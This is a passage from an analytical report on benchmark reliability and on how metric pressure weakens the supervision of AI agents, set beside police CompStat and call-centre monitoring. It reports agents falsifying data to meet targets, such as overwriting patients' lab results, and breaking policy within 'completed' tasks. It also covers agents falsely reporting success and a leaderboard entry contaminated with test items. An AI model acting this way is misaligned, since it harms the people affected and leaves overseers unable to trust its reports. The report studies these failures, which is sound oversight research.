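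A buyer who picks the winner will also expect too much of it. Its score implies a failure rate of about 6%, but its true rate is 10%. Testing each agent on 400 tasks would only halve the gap between first and last. The gap would be smaller if the failures were concentrated in a few tasks that every agent found hard, because luck would then matter less.

*TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard run by researchers at Princeton University, shows how close real scores can be. It lists 26 entries, each tested once on 50 tasks, so a single task is worth two percentage points. The top seven entries score between 50% and 56%, a difference of three tasks. The standard error of each of these scores is about seven points. The costs differ much more. The top entry cost $11.36 to run, while the fourth cost $180.49 and completed one task fewer.

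The same table ranks o4-mini High both first, with 56%, and 24th, with 18%, because the testers ran it with different surrounding software. A buyer who uses the model with other software cannot assume that the score still applies. Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard* compares complete agent systems on quality and cost. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) summarises the related research, in which the choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than the agent's design did, although design still mattered.

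The marking can also be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who checked the 50 airline tasks found errors in 24 of them, including incorrect answers in the marking key. In December 2025, the Princeton team removed one type of agent from its leaderboard after discovering that the agent's instructions contained examples from the test.

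### How buyers use scores

Some US government buyers have tested AI products themselves instead of relying on a public leaderboard. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 purchases at four agencies. One of the four, the General Services Administration, buys for the whole government. Its officials said they run leading models through a set of performance tests, partly to judge whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. The Defense Department's Maven programme gave small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to larger purchases.

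The main federal guidance on buying AI is the Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). As GAO summarises it, agencies should test a system before awarding a contract and keep monitoring it afterwards. Any independent evaluation should use data that the vendor cannot see and that resemble the data the system will handle in use. Hiding the data would prevent vendors from preparing for the exact test, but this kind of evaluation takes skilled staff. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that they had struggled to set effective criteria for choosing between vendors because they lacked technical expertise.

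OMB's December 2025 memo on avoiding bias in AI purchases allows vendors to evaluate their own systems, according to Hickok (2026) in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*.

The government is also expanding its capacity to test AI systems. In March 2026, GSA announced a partnership with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that will help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work. NIST (2026) plans to give agencies tools for measuring how well systems perform after deployment. By June, more than 25 agencies were using USAi, GSA's shared platform for testing AI, according to Bordoloi (2026).

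Outside government, many teams that build agents don't use formal benchmarks. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people responsible for 86 agents in use or on trial. They report that 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks and that 74% of the deployed agents depended mainly on human evaluation. Teams usually chose a model by trying the most powerful ones available on their own work. A company that buys a finished agent may have less opportunity to experiment than these teams, which built their own.

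Vendors describe a larger role for public scores. Sierra calls τ-bench the "de facto standard" for researchers, model builders and enterprises. Its *τ-Bench leaderboard* supports the claim about model builders by noting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Qwen have featured the benchmark in their releases. It does not report how many enterprises have chosen an agent because of its score. Tender documents that award points for a public score would be better evidence, but GAO's examples include none.

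Neither GAO nor Pan and colleagues measured whether a good score led people to supervise an agent less closely. GSA promotes its evaluation tools as a way to foster "transparency and trust", but greater trust does not necessarily mean fewer checks. False confidence reduced checking in Lijo's experiment, but the reviewer was a language model. Researchers could test whether a good score reduces checking by people if they added a benchmark score to the experiment proposed earlier and showed it to only half of the supervisors.

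GAO describes a case in which staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency found that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. They told the vendor but kept no record of this, and the agency continued with the vendor for another 12 months. Staff elsewhere who use the model under the same contract may not know about the problem, and so may trust the model more than the people who first tested it would.

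### Completed tasks that hide broken rules

Checking high-scoring agents less would be reasonable if they were safer. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested this by running three models on τ-bench and having GPT-5 read the transcripts for violations, such as breaking the company's policy, giving customers false information and ignoring their wishes. The table shows the results for the online shop.

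| Model | Tasks completed | Completed with no violation found | Share of completed tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |

Mistral ranks above Kimi on completed tasks but below it once violations count as failures. GPT-5 ranks first on both measures, so a buyer who chose the leader would have chosen well. Many of the violations were false statements rather than harmful actions, but Cao and colleagues counted all violations equally.

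GPT-5 judged its own work as well as its competitors'. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged successes from the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 95% of them, but this check could not reveal violations that GPT-5 had missed.

A supervisor who relies on an agent's own account of its work can be misled by what *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls false success, in which an agent reports that it has completed a task when it has failed.

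A ranking by completed tasks is most likely to favour rule-breaking when some tasks cannot be completed within the rules. Suppose this is true of 20 tasks out of 100. Agent X completes 76 of the other 80 and reports that it cannot do the 20. Agent Y completes only 72 of the 80 but breaks the rules to finish 10 of the 20. If the benchmark checks only whether an agent met the target, Y wins by 82 to 76. About 12% of Y's completed tasks involved a broken rule, but the score does not show this.

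### Agents under pressure to meet a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with the rules. In each scenario, an agent works in a sandbox containing files and tools. The researchers released the benchmark in December 2025 and later updated it with newer models.

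In one scenario, the agent must recruit at least 50 eligible patients a day for a clinical trial. The database holds 55 patients, but only 30 are eligible. The other 25 have a lab result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0. One model, Minimax-M2.7, treated these results as probable data-entry errors without evidence and overwrote all 25 with lower numbers. A dashboard that counted invitations would rank an agent that did this above one that invited only the 30 eligible patients.

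Every scenario has two variants with the same files, tools and rules. The mandated variant orders the agent to achieve the outcome, for example by telling it to make sure an analysis shows statistical significance. The incentivised variant gives the agent the target and a reason to want it, such as a better chance of publication, without ordering the agent to reach it. A panel of language models scored each run from 0 to 5 for severity, and a median of 3 or more counted as a violation. Violation rates for the 12 models in the updated version ranged from 0% to 62.8%, and nine models had rates of at least 25%. The table shows five of the 12.

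| Model | All runs | Incentivised | Mandated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Agents often broke the rules even when they were not directly ordered to reach the target. Li and colleagues compared each model's behaviour in two versions of a scenario. In 189 of these pairs, the model broke the rules in at least one version, and in 139 of those it did so in the incentivised version, which gave no direct order. However, both versions include a target, so the benchmark does not measure how often the same models would have broken the rules without one. The rates also do not predict how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because Li and colleagues designed the scenarios to create a conflict and no human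 verified the judges' scores.

Good behaviour in one job may not carry over to another. In two scenarios, agents had to analyse experimental data and report whether the results met certain thresholds. They committed violations in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. Experience with one version of a model can also be a poor guide to the next. The violation rate rose from 6.3% in GPT-5.1 to 21.2% in GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions of Grok. Rates fell in five of the nine model families that Li and colleagues compared, but only the increases for GPT and Grok were too large to attribute to chance.

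Models often recognised their own violations afterwards. Eleven of the 12 models had broken rules. When Li and colleagues asked these models to judge their own runs, seven identified at least 82% of their violations. A separate check by the same model might therefore alert a supervisor to some violations that a completion score does not show.

### Reliability and the case for benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested the reliability of agents using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, introduced technical faults and asked the agents how confident they were. Reliability improved only slightly over the period, although the models became much more accurate. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it consistently.

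The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, while Li and colleagues found increases in rule-breaking for GPT and Grok. The results most likely differ because τ-bench has a correct outcome that the agent can reach within the rules, whereas Li and colleagues tested what agents do when following the rules would keep them from reaching the target. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, the same kind of error that the invented refund dashboard left out.

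Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that completes 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it works on its own. This assumes that the reviewer will catch the failures, which may be too optimistic, since people missed many failures in Anthropic's test and in *Looks Fine to Me*. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers could game reliability scores and create "a false sense of security", or use the scores to justify deploying agents too early.

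Without benchmarks, buyers would have to rely on vendors' demonstrations and personal impressions, which are harder to compare and can also inspire too much confidence. A large difference in scores is informative even on a small test. For example, chance alone would not explain the gap between 56% and 10% on the Princeton leaderboard.

Public benchmarks also allow outsiders to find mistakes. Entries on Sierra's leaderboard can include complete recordings of the agent's conversations, so researchers can see how it earned its score. Open access to τ-bench let researchers discover the faulty airline tasks and let Cao and colleagues find violations in completed tasks. Sierra has since incorporated corrections from the benchmark's users.

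Testing for rule-breaking need not be expensive either. Li and colleagues estimate that testing 21 models, including the older versions, cost $1,500 to $2,500, or about $70 to $120 per model. Many buyers could afford to test the agents they were considering in this way.

### How much a clean record proves

Once an agent is in use, its supervisors can also judge it by its record. If an agent's true incident rate were 0.6%, its chance of completing 500 tasks without an incident would be 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, such a record therefore rules out only rates above about 0.6%. An agent with this record that handles 10,000 tasks a month could still cause up to 60 incidents a month.

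A clean result on a small benchmark proves much less. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 40 scenarios, but by the same calculation its true violation rate on scenarios of that kind could be as high as 7.2%. Li and colleagues use a slightly more cautious method and put the limit at 8.81%.

These limits assume that future tasks will resemble past ones and that supervisors notice every incident. If they notice only half, the limit after 500 apparently clean tasks rises from 0.6% to about 1.2%, which is too high for a supervisor whose approval threshold is 1%. For actions so damaging that the threshold is 0.1%, supervisors would need about 3,000 clean tasks, even if they noticed every incident.

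Comparing many agents makes a clean record even less convincing. If 20 agents all have a true incident rate of 0.6%, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will complete 500 tasks without an incident. A dashboard that ranks agents by incidents would put that agent first, even though it is no safer than the others.

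## CompStat: police commanders judged on crime figures

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has judged its precinct commanders on crime figures since 1994, and many other forces have copied its system, CompStat. The police record doesn't cover supervisors of AI agents, but it is long, and in recent years it has included a regular outside count of how often working supervisors approve actions they should have rejected. The evidence on AI agents has no such count. Sergeants usually review a police officer's action after it has happened, so the closest comparison is with people who review an agent's finished work, not those who answer its permission requests.

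### From the crime map to the commander's career

William Bratton, then the police commissioner, introduced CompStat (short for "compare statistics") with a focus on index crime, the serious offences such as murder, rape and robbery that the FBI tracks nationally. *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) describes a system in which each commander answers for one area of the city. Staff map recent crimes there, and the department uses the data to find patterns, set targets and judge results. Commanders must account for their figures at frequent, often combative meetings with the department's leaders. The commanders in turn monitor their officers, including how many arrests they make and tickets they write.

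A commander with poor figures risks humiliation in front of colleagues and removal from command. A retired officer quoted in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) said commanders "lived in mortal fear of being embarrassed or removed". Because CompStat combines measurement, targets, comparison with peers and a threat to careers, its history cannot show the effect of a ranking alone.

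Commanders want serious crime to fall and their officers to look busy. They have limited control over how many crimes people commit, but much more over whom their officers arrest and how those officers record victims' reports.

### Why closer monitoring can discourage the best work

Eckhouse explains the effect of monitoring with a game between an officer and a boss. The officer can shirk, for instance by sleeping on duty, long known in New York as "cooping". The officer can also do guaranteed work, such as arresting people for minor drug offences, which reliably produces a result to report. Or the officer can do long-term work, such as cultivating an informant or investigating a complicated case, which may produce nothing. The boss values long-term work most, even allowing for the failures, but cannot tell an officer whose investigation has stalled from one who has done nothing.

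The boss first sets m, the probability of checking on the officer before handing out rewards. If the boss checks and the officer has no results to show, the officer receives a penalty, z. Without monitoring, shirking is worth ys to the officer, guaranteed work is worth yg, and long-term work is worth yl. Both yg and yl already account for the officer's effort, and yl also includes the expected reward. Here p is the probability that long-term work succeeds, whereas in the approval model it is the risk of harm.

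The table gives Eckhouse's formulas with invented numbers: ys = 10.5, yg = 8, yl = 10, p = 0.3 and z = 10.

| Choice | Payoff to the officer | m = 0 | m = 0.2 | m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirking | ys − mz | **10.5** | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Guaranteed work | yg | 8 | 8 | **8** |
| Long-term work | yl − (1 − p)mz | 10 | **8.6** | 6.5 |

With no monitoring, the officer shirks. A 20% chance of a check is enough to make long-term work the best choice, but at 50% the officer switches to minor arrests. The officer is no lazier or less public-spirited than before, but long-term work fails 70% of the time, and more frequent checks make each failure more likely to be punished. Minor arrests are guaranteed to succeed and carry no such risk.

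In this example, long-term work is the officer's best choice only when m is between about 0.17 and 0.29. If shirking were worth 12 instead of 10.5, the officer would shirk until m reached 0.4 and then switch straight to guaranteed work. No amount of monitoring would then produce long-term work, which is what the boss wants most.

A supervisor who spends ten minutes checking an AI agent's request and finds nothing wrong is in a similar position to a detective whose case has stalled. The check was worth making, but on a dashboard of tickets closed per hour it looks the same as slow work. Most careful checks find nothing, because most requests are safe. If one check in 50 finds a problem, p is 0.02, and with the other payoffs unchanged, careful checking would never be the best choice. The supervisor would shirk until m reached 0.25 and then switch to guaranteed work.

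A throughput ranking of supervisors differs from CompStat in two ways, and both make the ranking look worse. A detective who solves the case escapes the penalty, but a supervisor who catches a wrongful refund may get no credit on a dashboard that counts only closed tickets. Monitoring arrests also at least discourages officers from sleeping in their cars, since they make no arrests while asleep. Monitoring speed would reward the shirking it is supposed to prevent, because supervisors can improve their figures by approving requests without reading them.

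### Arrests and crime reports in 47 departments

Eckhouse tested the model on 47 police departments in large American cities over 23 years. The departments adopted CompStat at different times, so Eckhouse could compare each one before and after adoption while allowing for nationwide changes from year to year. The ranges in the table reflect different sets of control variables.

| Outcome | Change associated with CompStat |
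|---|---|
| Minor arrests per city each year, including New York | about 20,200 to 20,500 more |
| Minor arrests per city each year, excluding New York | about 3,600 to 4,000 more |
| Minor arrests as a share of all arrests | 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points higher |
| Reported rapes that police classed as unfounded | 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points higher |
| Reported serious crimes | no detectable change |

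New York affects the first figure so much mainly because its police force is so large. The estimate without New York better reflects what happened elsewhere, and still equals about 12% of the minor arrests in a typical city. Some residents may have welcomed those arrests, since the category includes vandalism and drunkenness as well as drug offences. But they are the kind of work the model predicts, because an officer who needs an arrest can nearly always make one for a minor offence.

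The figures on rape are the most troubling. Police class a report as unfounded when they conclude that the crime did not happen, which removes it from the count of serious crime. On average they classed 6.8% of reported rapes as unfounded, and CompStat was associated with an increase of roughly a quarter in that share. Eckhouse found no meaningful change for car theft or murder. If better record-keeping explained the increase for rape, the share should have risen for those crimes too, since false reports of car theft are a familiar insurance fraud.

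A sergeant or detective who wrongly closes a rape report lets something dangerous through, like a supervisor who gives a false approval. In 2002, New York police recorded a series of sexual assaults in one neighbourhood as trespassing and other minor offences. The attacker grew bolder over two months. Nobody connected the cases until police caught the man and he confessed. A detective then searched the precinct's files and found them.

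Eckhouse could not randomly assign cities to adopt CompStat, so a change in local politics at about the same time could explain some of the differences. Crime was not already rising or falling systematically in the years before adoption, which makes this explanation less likely. Most cities also did not adopt CompStat in a crisis, and local newspapers typically reported it briefly, as new technology.

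### Whether CompStat reduced crime

Many people who know New York policing well believe that CompStat worked. The NYPD reported a fall of almost 80% in index crime since 1990, most of it after 1994. Eterno and colleagues list six works that give the police, and especially CompStat, nearly all the credit. These include Bratton's memoir, a 2001 report by Kelling and Sousa for the Manhattan Institute think tank, and Zimring's 2011 study, which describes the fall as record-breaking. Eterno and colleagues also list researchers who are less confident that the police were responsible.

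Both groups often rely on crimes recorded by the police, which CompStat gives officers a reason to change. Eterno and colleagues doubt these figures because emergency-room visits for assault in the city rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the NYPD reported a substantial decline. Hospital use can change for other reasons, but a 90% increase is hard to reconcile with a large fall in violence.

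Murder is much harder to hide than assault, so a real effect on violence should appear in the murder figures. Eckhouse found no reduction in murder or any other serious crime after departments adopted CompStat. The estimate for all serious crime is close to zero but imprecise, with a margin of error of plus or minus about 6,000 reported crimes per city each year. A modest benefit is therefore possible in some cities, and New York, which invented the system and applied it aggressively, could have gained more than the cities that copied it. If so, an organisation might reasonably accept some distortion in return, as might a company whose ranking of AI agents got customers served faster.

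### What retired officers remembered

In March 2012, Eterno and colleagues emailed an anonymous survey to 4,069 retired NYPD officers, of whom 48% replied. After removing those who retired before 1981 or gave no usable year, they had 1,770 responses. They asked whether the officers personally knew of crime reports changed to make the figures look better. They also asked the officers to rate, from 1 (least) to 10 (most), how much pressure management put on precinct staff to do various things.

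| | Retired 1981–93 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of altered crime reports | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Pressure to reduce index crime | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Pressure to downgrade index crimes to lesser offences | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Pressure to report crime accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |
| Pressure to obey legal and constitutional rules | 6.35 | 6.59 | 5.95 |

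In the first CompStat years, pressure to cut crime rose, and pressure to obey the law rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. Pressure to cut crime exceeded pressure to obey the law only in the last group, where knowledge of altered reports also rose most. Eterno and colleagues suggest that after years of falling crime, commanders found it increasingly hard to report another fall. If they are right, a company that tests a leaderboard of AI agents for three months could miss its worst effects, because the easy improvements come first.

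However, the groups had different amounts of time in which to see a false report, which complicates the comparison. The survey asked officers who retired in 1994 or later to describe only what happened from 1994 onwards, so someone who retired in 1996 had about two years to draw on, while someone who retired in 2010 had about 16. More of the later group would know of at least one case even if cheating had been equally common throughout. Officers who retired before 1994 could draw on a whole career, which biases the comparison between the first two groups in the opposite direction. The small rise from 30.3% to 34.5% between those groups may therefore understate the effect of CompStat's arrival.

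Some respondents were recalling events from 20 or 30 years earlier, which makes their answers less reliable, and they could have heard about those events from a colleague. Respondents had all registered on a voluntary NYPD database of retirees willing to help the department in an emergency. Eterno and colleagues think this made them more favourable to the NYPD than other retirees, though those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

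Officers who reported more pressure to downgrade crimes were also more likely to know of altered reports. Each extra point of pressure to downgrade was associated with 36% higher odds of knowing of altered reports, and each extra point of pressure to report accurately with 12% lower odds. This is consistent with Campbell's law, which Eterno and colleagues cite. But the same officers answered both questions, and an officer who had seen a report altered might well conclude that management wanted it.

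The NYPD had already faced similar allegations. Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn, secretly recorded supervisors telling whole shifts not to take a robbery report unless the victim would come to the station house, and an internal investigation later confirmed his account. In January 2011 the police commissioner appointed three former federal prosecutors to review how the department audited crime reports. They did not examine the written complaints, but they reported in 2013 that glaring errors persisted in some precincts even though supervisors had checked the crime reports before they became final. The prosecutors thought this could mean that supervisors were not reviewing reports properly or, at worst, were "complicit in the downgrading".

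### Sergeants who approved unlawful stops

Stop-and-frisk, a different part of New York policing, offers a better test of supervision. In 2013 a federal court ruled that the NYPD's stop-and-frisk practices were unconstitutional, and the department has been under a court-appointed monitor ever since. The cases concern Terry stops, in which an officer stops someone who is not free to leave (NYPD Monitor, 2025). The officer must fill in a report, and a sergeant or lieutenant then decides whether the stop, and any frisk or search, was lawful. The monitor's team later judges a sample of the same stops.

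The current monitor, the lawyer Mylan Denerstein, compared these judgments for the first half of 2025. The table shows the share of encounters that each group of reviewers found unlawful, calculated from figures in the *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (Denerstein, 2026).

| Reviewer | Stops | Frisks | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-line supervisors | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| Senior officers in the same commands | 8% | 12% | 14% |
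| The NYPD's central auditors | 8% | 19% | 18% |
| The monitor's team | 11% | 27% | 27% |

Supervisors rejected about 10 of every 1,000 stops. If the monitor is right, about 110 were unlawful, so supervisors approved at least 90% of the unlawful stops even if all 10 rejections were correct. The monitor's standard could be too strict, but the NYPD's own auditors also found eight times as many unlawful stops as the supervisors did.

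In the third quarter, supervisors again approved nearly everything, according to the NYPD Monitor (2026). *Compliance Snapshot of NYPD's Stop, Frisk, and Search Practices* (Denerstein, 2026) reports that in the fourth quarter supervisors found 2% of stops, 8% of frisks and 8% of searches unlawful, while the monitor found 9%, 24% and 25% unlawful. Supervisors therefore missed at least three-quarters of the unlawful stops and two-thirds of the unlawful frisks and searches. They made these errors on the job while reviewing real stops, so the high miss rate among Anthropic's paid testers was probably not just a product of an artificial task.

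Supervisors had little to lose by approving an unlawful stop. Over the 12 months to September 2024, the NYPD's auditors identified 4,458 improper stops, frisks or searches. Commands formally disciplined officers for eight of them and put a negative comment on file for another 110 (Denerstein, 2025, *Twenty-Sixth Report of the Independent Monitor*). In more than 97% of cases, officers received at most instruction or training. One sergeant in a Bronx precinct received 21 notices in a year for failing to spot unlawful actions, and faced nothing more severe than instruction or training. In the approval model, such a supervisor's share of any loss, s, is close to zero, so the supervisor approves almost everything.

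Some of the gap may come from what the reviewers looked at. A stop report is the officer's own account, and the monitor's team found reports whose stock phrases did not match the body-camera video. *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds* (Lane, 2026) describes several cases in which officers on one team wrote similar accounts of different encounters and the same supervisor reviewed them. A sergeant who reads only the report can be as badly informed as someone who relies on an AI agent's summary of its own work.

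Commanders' preference for active officers may also contribute. When the department's early-warning programme flagged officers for repeated problems, their commanders often defended them as "active" cops. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 83% of the stops that officers initiated themselves were lawful, compared with 95% of those that began with an emergency or service call. Specialised units make mostly self-initiated stops, and Lane reports that 17% of their stops were unlawful in 2025, against 6% for other officers. An officer who wants to look productive can make more self-initiated stops at will, much like the guaranteed work Eckhouse describes.

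This evidence does not prove that crime figures made the sergeants lenient. The monitor did not compare supervisors under heavy and light pressure to cut crime. Senior officers in the commands are closer to the CompStat meetings, yet they found eight times as many unlawful stops as the sergeants below them. If leniency simply rose with CompStat pressure, the senior officers would have found fewer. Loyalty to a team, weak legal knowledge and the lack of consequences could all lead sergeants to approve the same stops without any dashboard.

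In response, an NYPD spokesperson told the Queens Eagle for *NYPD units continued unconstitutional stops in 2025, federal monitor finds* that reported stops had fallen from more than 680,000 in 2011 to fewer than 30,000 in 2025, and acknowledged that there was more work to do. The drop greatly reduced the number of people exposed to a wrongful stop, but it did not make the remaining reviews strict. Similarly, Yan's participants did not become stricter when they had fewer of an AI agent's actions to review.

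Officers also do not report every stop. The monitor believes that they left almost 10,000 unreported in 2025, according to *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor* (Lau, 2026). If so, supervisors never saw reports of about a quarter of all stops. An operator who switches off an AI agent's permission requests creates a similar gap in what supervisors see.

### ComplianceStat

In January 2024 the NYPD began to use CompStat's methods on this problem. Through a new system called ComplianceStat, the department judges commanders on whether their officers' stops are lawful and properly recorded, as a counter-metric to the crime figures. Before each meeting, headquarters staff watch a sample of body-camera videos from one part of the city. When a video appears to show a stop, they look for the matching report. They send their findings to the local commanders, who must explain any failures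 to the department's leaders in person.

Southern Brooklyn went through this three times in four months.

| Meeting | Videos reviewed | Encounters that may have lacked a required form |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 200 | 23 (12%) |
| January 2025 | 180 | 17 (9%) |
| March 2025 | 175 | 2 (1%) |

After the first meeting, commands mostly gave the officers involved more instruction, and little changed. After the second, the borough added staff to a compliance team that had been one sergeant for 13 commands, and reviewed 1,091 videos itself. One precinct lost its commander and two other senior officers, and another lost its whole specialised team.

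Chance does not explain a fall from 12% to 1%, but corrections made before the audit might explain part of it. Reviewers in the borough and its precincts found 105 stops for which officers had not written a report at the time. If officers wrote those reports before headquarters took its sample, the 1% partly reflects the borough's checking rather than better habits on the street. The improvement in discipline did not last, and headquarters recalled the borough in January 2026 because its commands had again stopped disciplining officers who repeatedly broke the rules.

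ComplianceStat also shows that a counter-metric can favour what is easy to count. In Denerstein's view, commands' plans for improving their results focused too much on switching on cameras and finishing forms on time, and too little on whether stops were constitutional. The NYC Comptroller (2025) also found that more than half of the precincts' self-inspections were missing in the months it sampled.

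The people running the meetings did try to distinguish good results from empty ones. When a specialised team in northern Brooklyn reported no stops, they did not believe it and disbanded the team. At a meeting about Manhattan, they asked a commander why a precinct with a history of violence had recorded so few stops. The commander described a focused plan for reducing violence that did not depend on officers choosing people to stop, and the monitor's team found the answer convincing. A questioner who knows the work can sometimes tell a stalled project from idleness, which Eckhouse's boss could not do. Shopify's head of engineering similarly asked the heaviest users of AI tokens what they were doing.

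Results across the city improved during 2025, but the size of the improvement depends on who counted. The table compares the last quarter of 2024 with the last quarter of 2025.

| Measure | Stops | Frisks | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that were more than 85% lawful, by the NYPD's own audits | 80% → 94% | 39% → 71% | 31% → 54% |
| Encounters that were lawful, by the monitor's audits | 89% → 91% | 71% → 76% | 73% → 75% |

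The first row suggests rapid progress, but the changes in the second are too small to rule out chance. Both rows could be accurate, because a command that improves from 84% to 86% crosses the threshold without changing the citywide average much. Chance could also move a command across the threshold, since the NYPD's auditors looked at only about 20 reports per command in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The auditors were more lenient than the monitor on frisks. In the last quarter of 2025 they found 11% unlawful while the monitor found 24%, a gap of 13 points, compared with eight earlier in the year.

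ComplianceStat may not have caused whatever improvement there was. The NYPD introduced the system without a comparison group and also made other changes in 2025. In February the police commissioner ordered proper discipline for repeated or deliberate violations, and in November the department abolished one type of specialised team. According to the Denerstein report of October 2025, it was too early to tell whether the meetings would improve supervision. By the end of the year, first-line supervisors were still approving 98% of stops.

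Denerstein nevertheless thinks the method can work if poor supervision reliably leads to discipline or reassignment, as poor crime figures do under CompStat. Events in southern Brooklyn give this some support, since instruction alone had achieved little before senior officers lost their posts. A company with AI agents would be doing the equivalent if it took approval authority away from supervisors who repeatedly gave false approvals, and did so as readily as it rewarded speed.

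### Fewer arrests in Los Angeles

Holding police more accountable for mistakes can also make them do less. The economist Canice Prendergast found that arrests in Los Angeles fell when the police became more accountable to the public. Complaints mostly reveal wrongful arrests, because people who are wrongly let go keep quiet and their later victims may never learn that the police missed a chance to arrest the offender. Officers can therefore protect themselves by making fewer arrests, much as heart surgeons could protect their figures by turning away the sickest patients.

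Whether fewer arrests are a loss depends on which arrests disappear. In the monitor's sample from late 2025, 38% of lawful stops in New York ended in an arrest, compared with 5% of unlawful ones. At those rates, 1,000 reported stops would lead to about 346 arrests from the 910 lawful stops and about five from the 90 unlawful ones. If stricter supervisors prevented only the unlawful stops, the city would lose just over 1% of these arrests. If nervous officers instead made half as many stops of each kind, the city would lose half the arrests, and 9% of the remaining stops would still be unlawful.

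## Call centres and sales floors judged on speed and volume

Call centres can measure their staff more closely than police forces can, because the phone system records when every call begins and ends. Banks can count sales just as easily. In both settings, managers are responsible for both their team's figures and how the team treats customers, much like a supervisor of AI agents who appears on a leaderboard. The evidence from call centres and banks concerns human workers, but companies now judge AI customer-service agents on similar measures.

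### Average handling time

Average handling time is the total time a worker spends on calls, including time on hold and time writing notes afterwards, divided by the number of calls. If a typical call takes four minutes of talk, half a minute on hold and a minute and a half of notes, the average is six minutes and the worker can take ten calls an hour. Managers use the average to decide how many people a shift needs. Software usually shows the figures to a team leader, who can sort the team from fastest to slowest.

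A worker can lower their average handling time by knowing the products better or typing faster, but also by transferring callers to another department, telling them to try something and ring back, or hanging up. The average alone does not show which of these the worker did.

Suppose 100 customers each have a problem that takes six minutes to solve, so a careful worker needs 600 minutes. A second worker ends 30 of the calls after two minutes without solving anything and finishes in 480 minutes, an average of 4.8 minutes per call, which makes this worker look like the fastest on the team. The 30 customers ring back and reach colleagues, who spend six minutes with each. The centre has now spent 660 minutes on these customers, 10% more than the careful worker needed, but its average handling time has fallen to about 5.1 minutes because it has taken 130 calls instead of 100.

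A team leader could discover this by listening to recordings, but has time for only a few. If a worker mishandles 3% of calls and the leader listens to five a month, the leader has about a 14% chance each month of hearing a bad one. The leader sees the worker's handling time on screen every day. A leader whose own team is ranked on speed also has little reason to listen to more calls, since telling the worker to slow down would lower the team's ranking.

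### What studies of call-centre monitoring measured

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues tested the "rational cheater" model, in which employees cheat whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. They worked with a call-centre company that varied how often it checked its workers' reports for false claims. A significant fraction of the workers cheated more when checks became rarer, as the model predicts. A substantial proportion did not, and whether workers responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them.

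Checking reports therefore prevents some cheating, though many people would be honest anyway. The same is probably true of operators who report their own AI agents' results. But the experiment measured only workers, so it does not show how much cheating their supervisors would have tolerated.

Comparing workers with each other can give them a reason to cheat. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List studied more than 6,500 calls to donors by more than 80 call-centre workers. Paying workers according to their relative performance made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of colleagues. The study did not measure effects on supervisors or test ranking separately from pay.

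More frequent monitoring may improve quality if the company monitors quality. In the first of two field studies in *The Invisible Eye*, Bhave (2014) found that employees scored better on call quality when less time passed between assessments. The second study, in two call centres, matched employees with their supervisors. The paper examines how monitoring relates to employees' performance, but not which bad calls supervisors let pass.

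Across many kinds of work, the average benefit of electronic monitoring seems to be small or absent. Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, pooled earlier studies and found no evidence that it improves performance, but found that it increases stress. An early version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), reports that workers had more positive attitudes where employers monitored them more openly and less invasively. An average near zero can include schemes that help and schemes that harm, so it does not contradict Bhave. Still, a company should not assume that a new dashboard will raise output enough to cover its cost.

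### How Wells Fargo set and ranked sales

The Wells Fargo scandal is much more informative about supervisors. For years, employees of the American bank opened accounts and ordered cards that customers had not requested. In September 2016 the bank incurred $185 million in fines and penalties, according to MPR News' *Wells Fargo will fight OSHA order to pay whistleblower $5.4 million* (2017).

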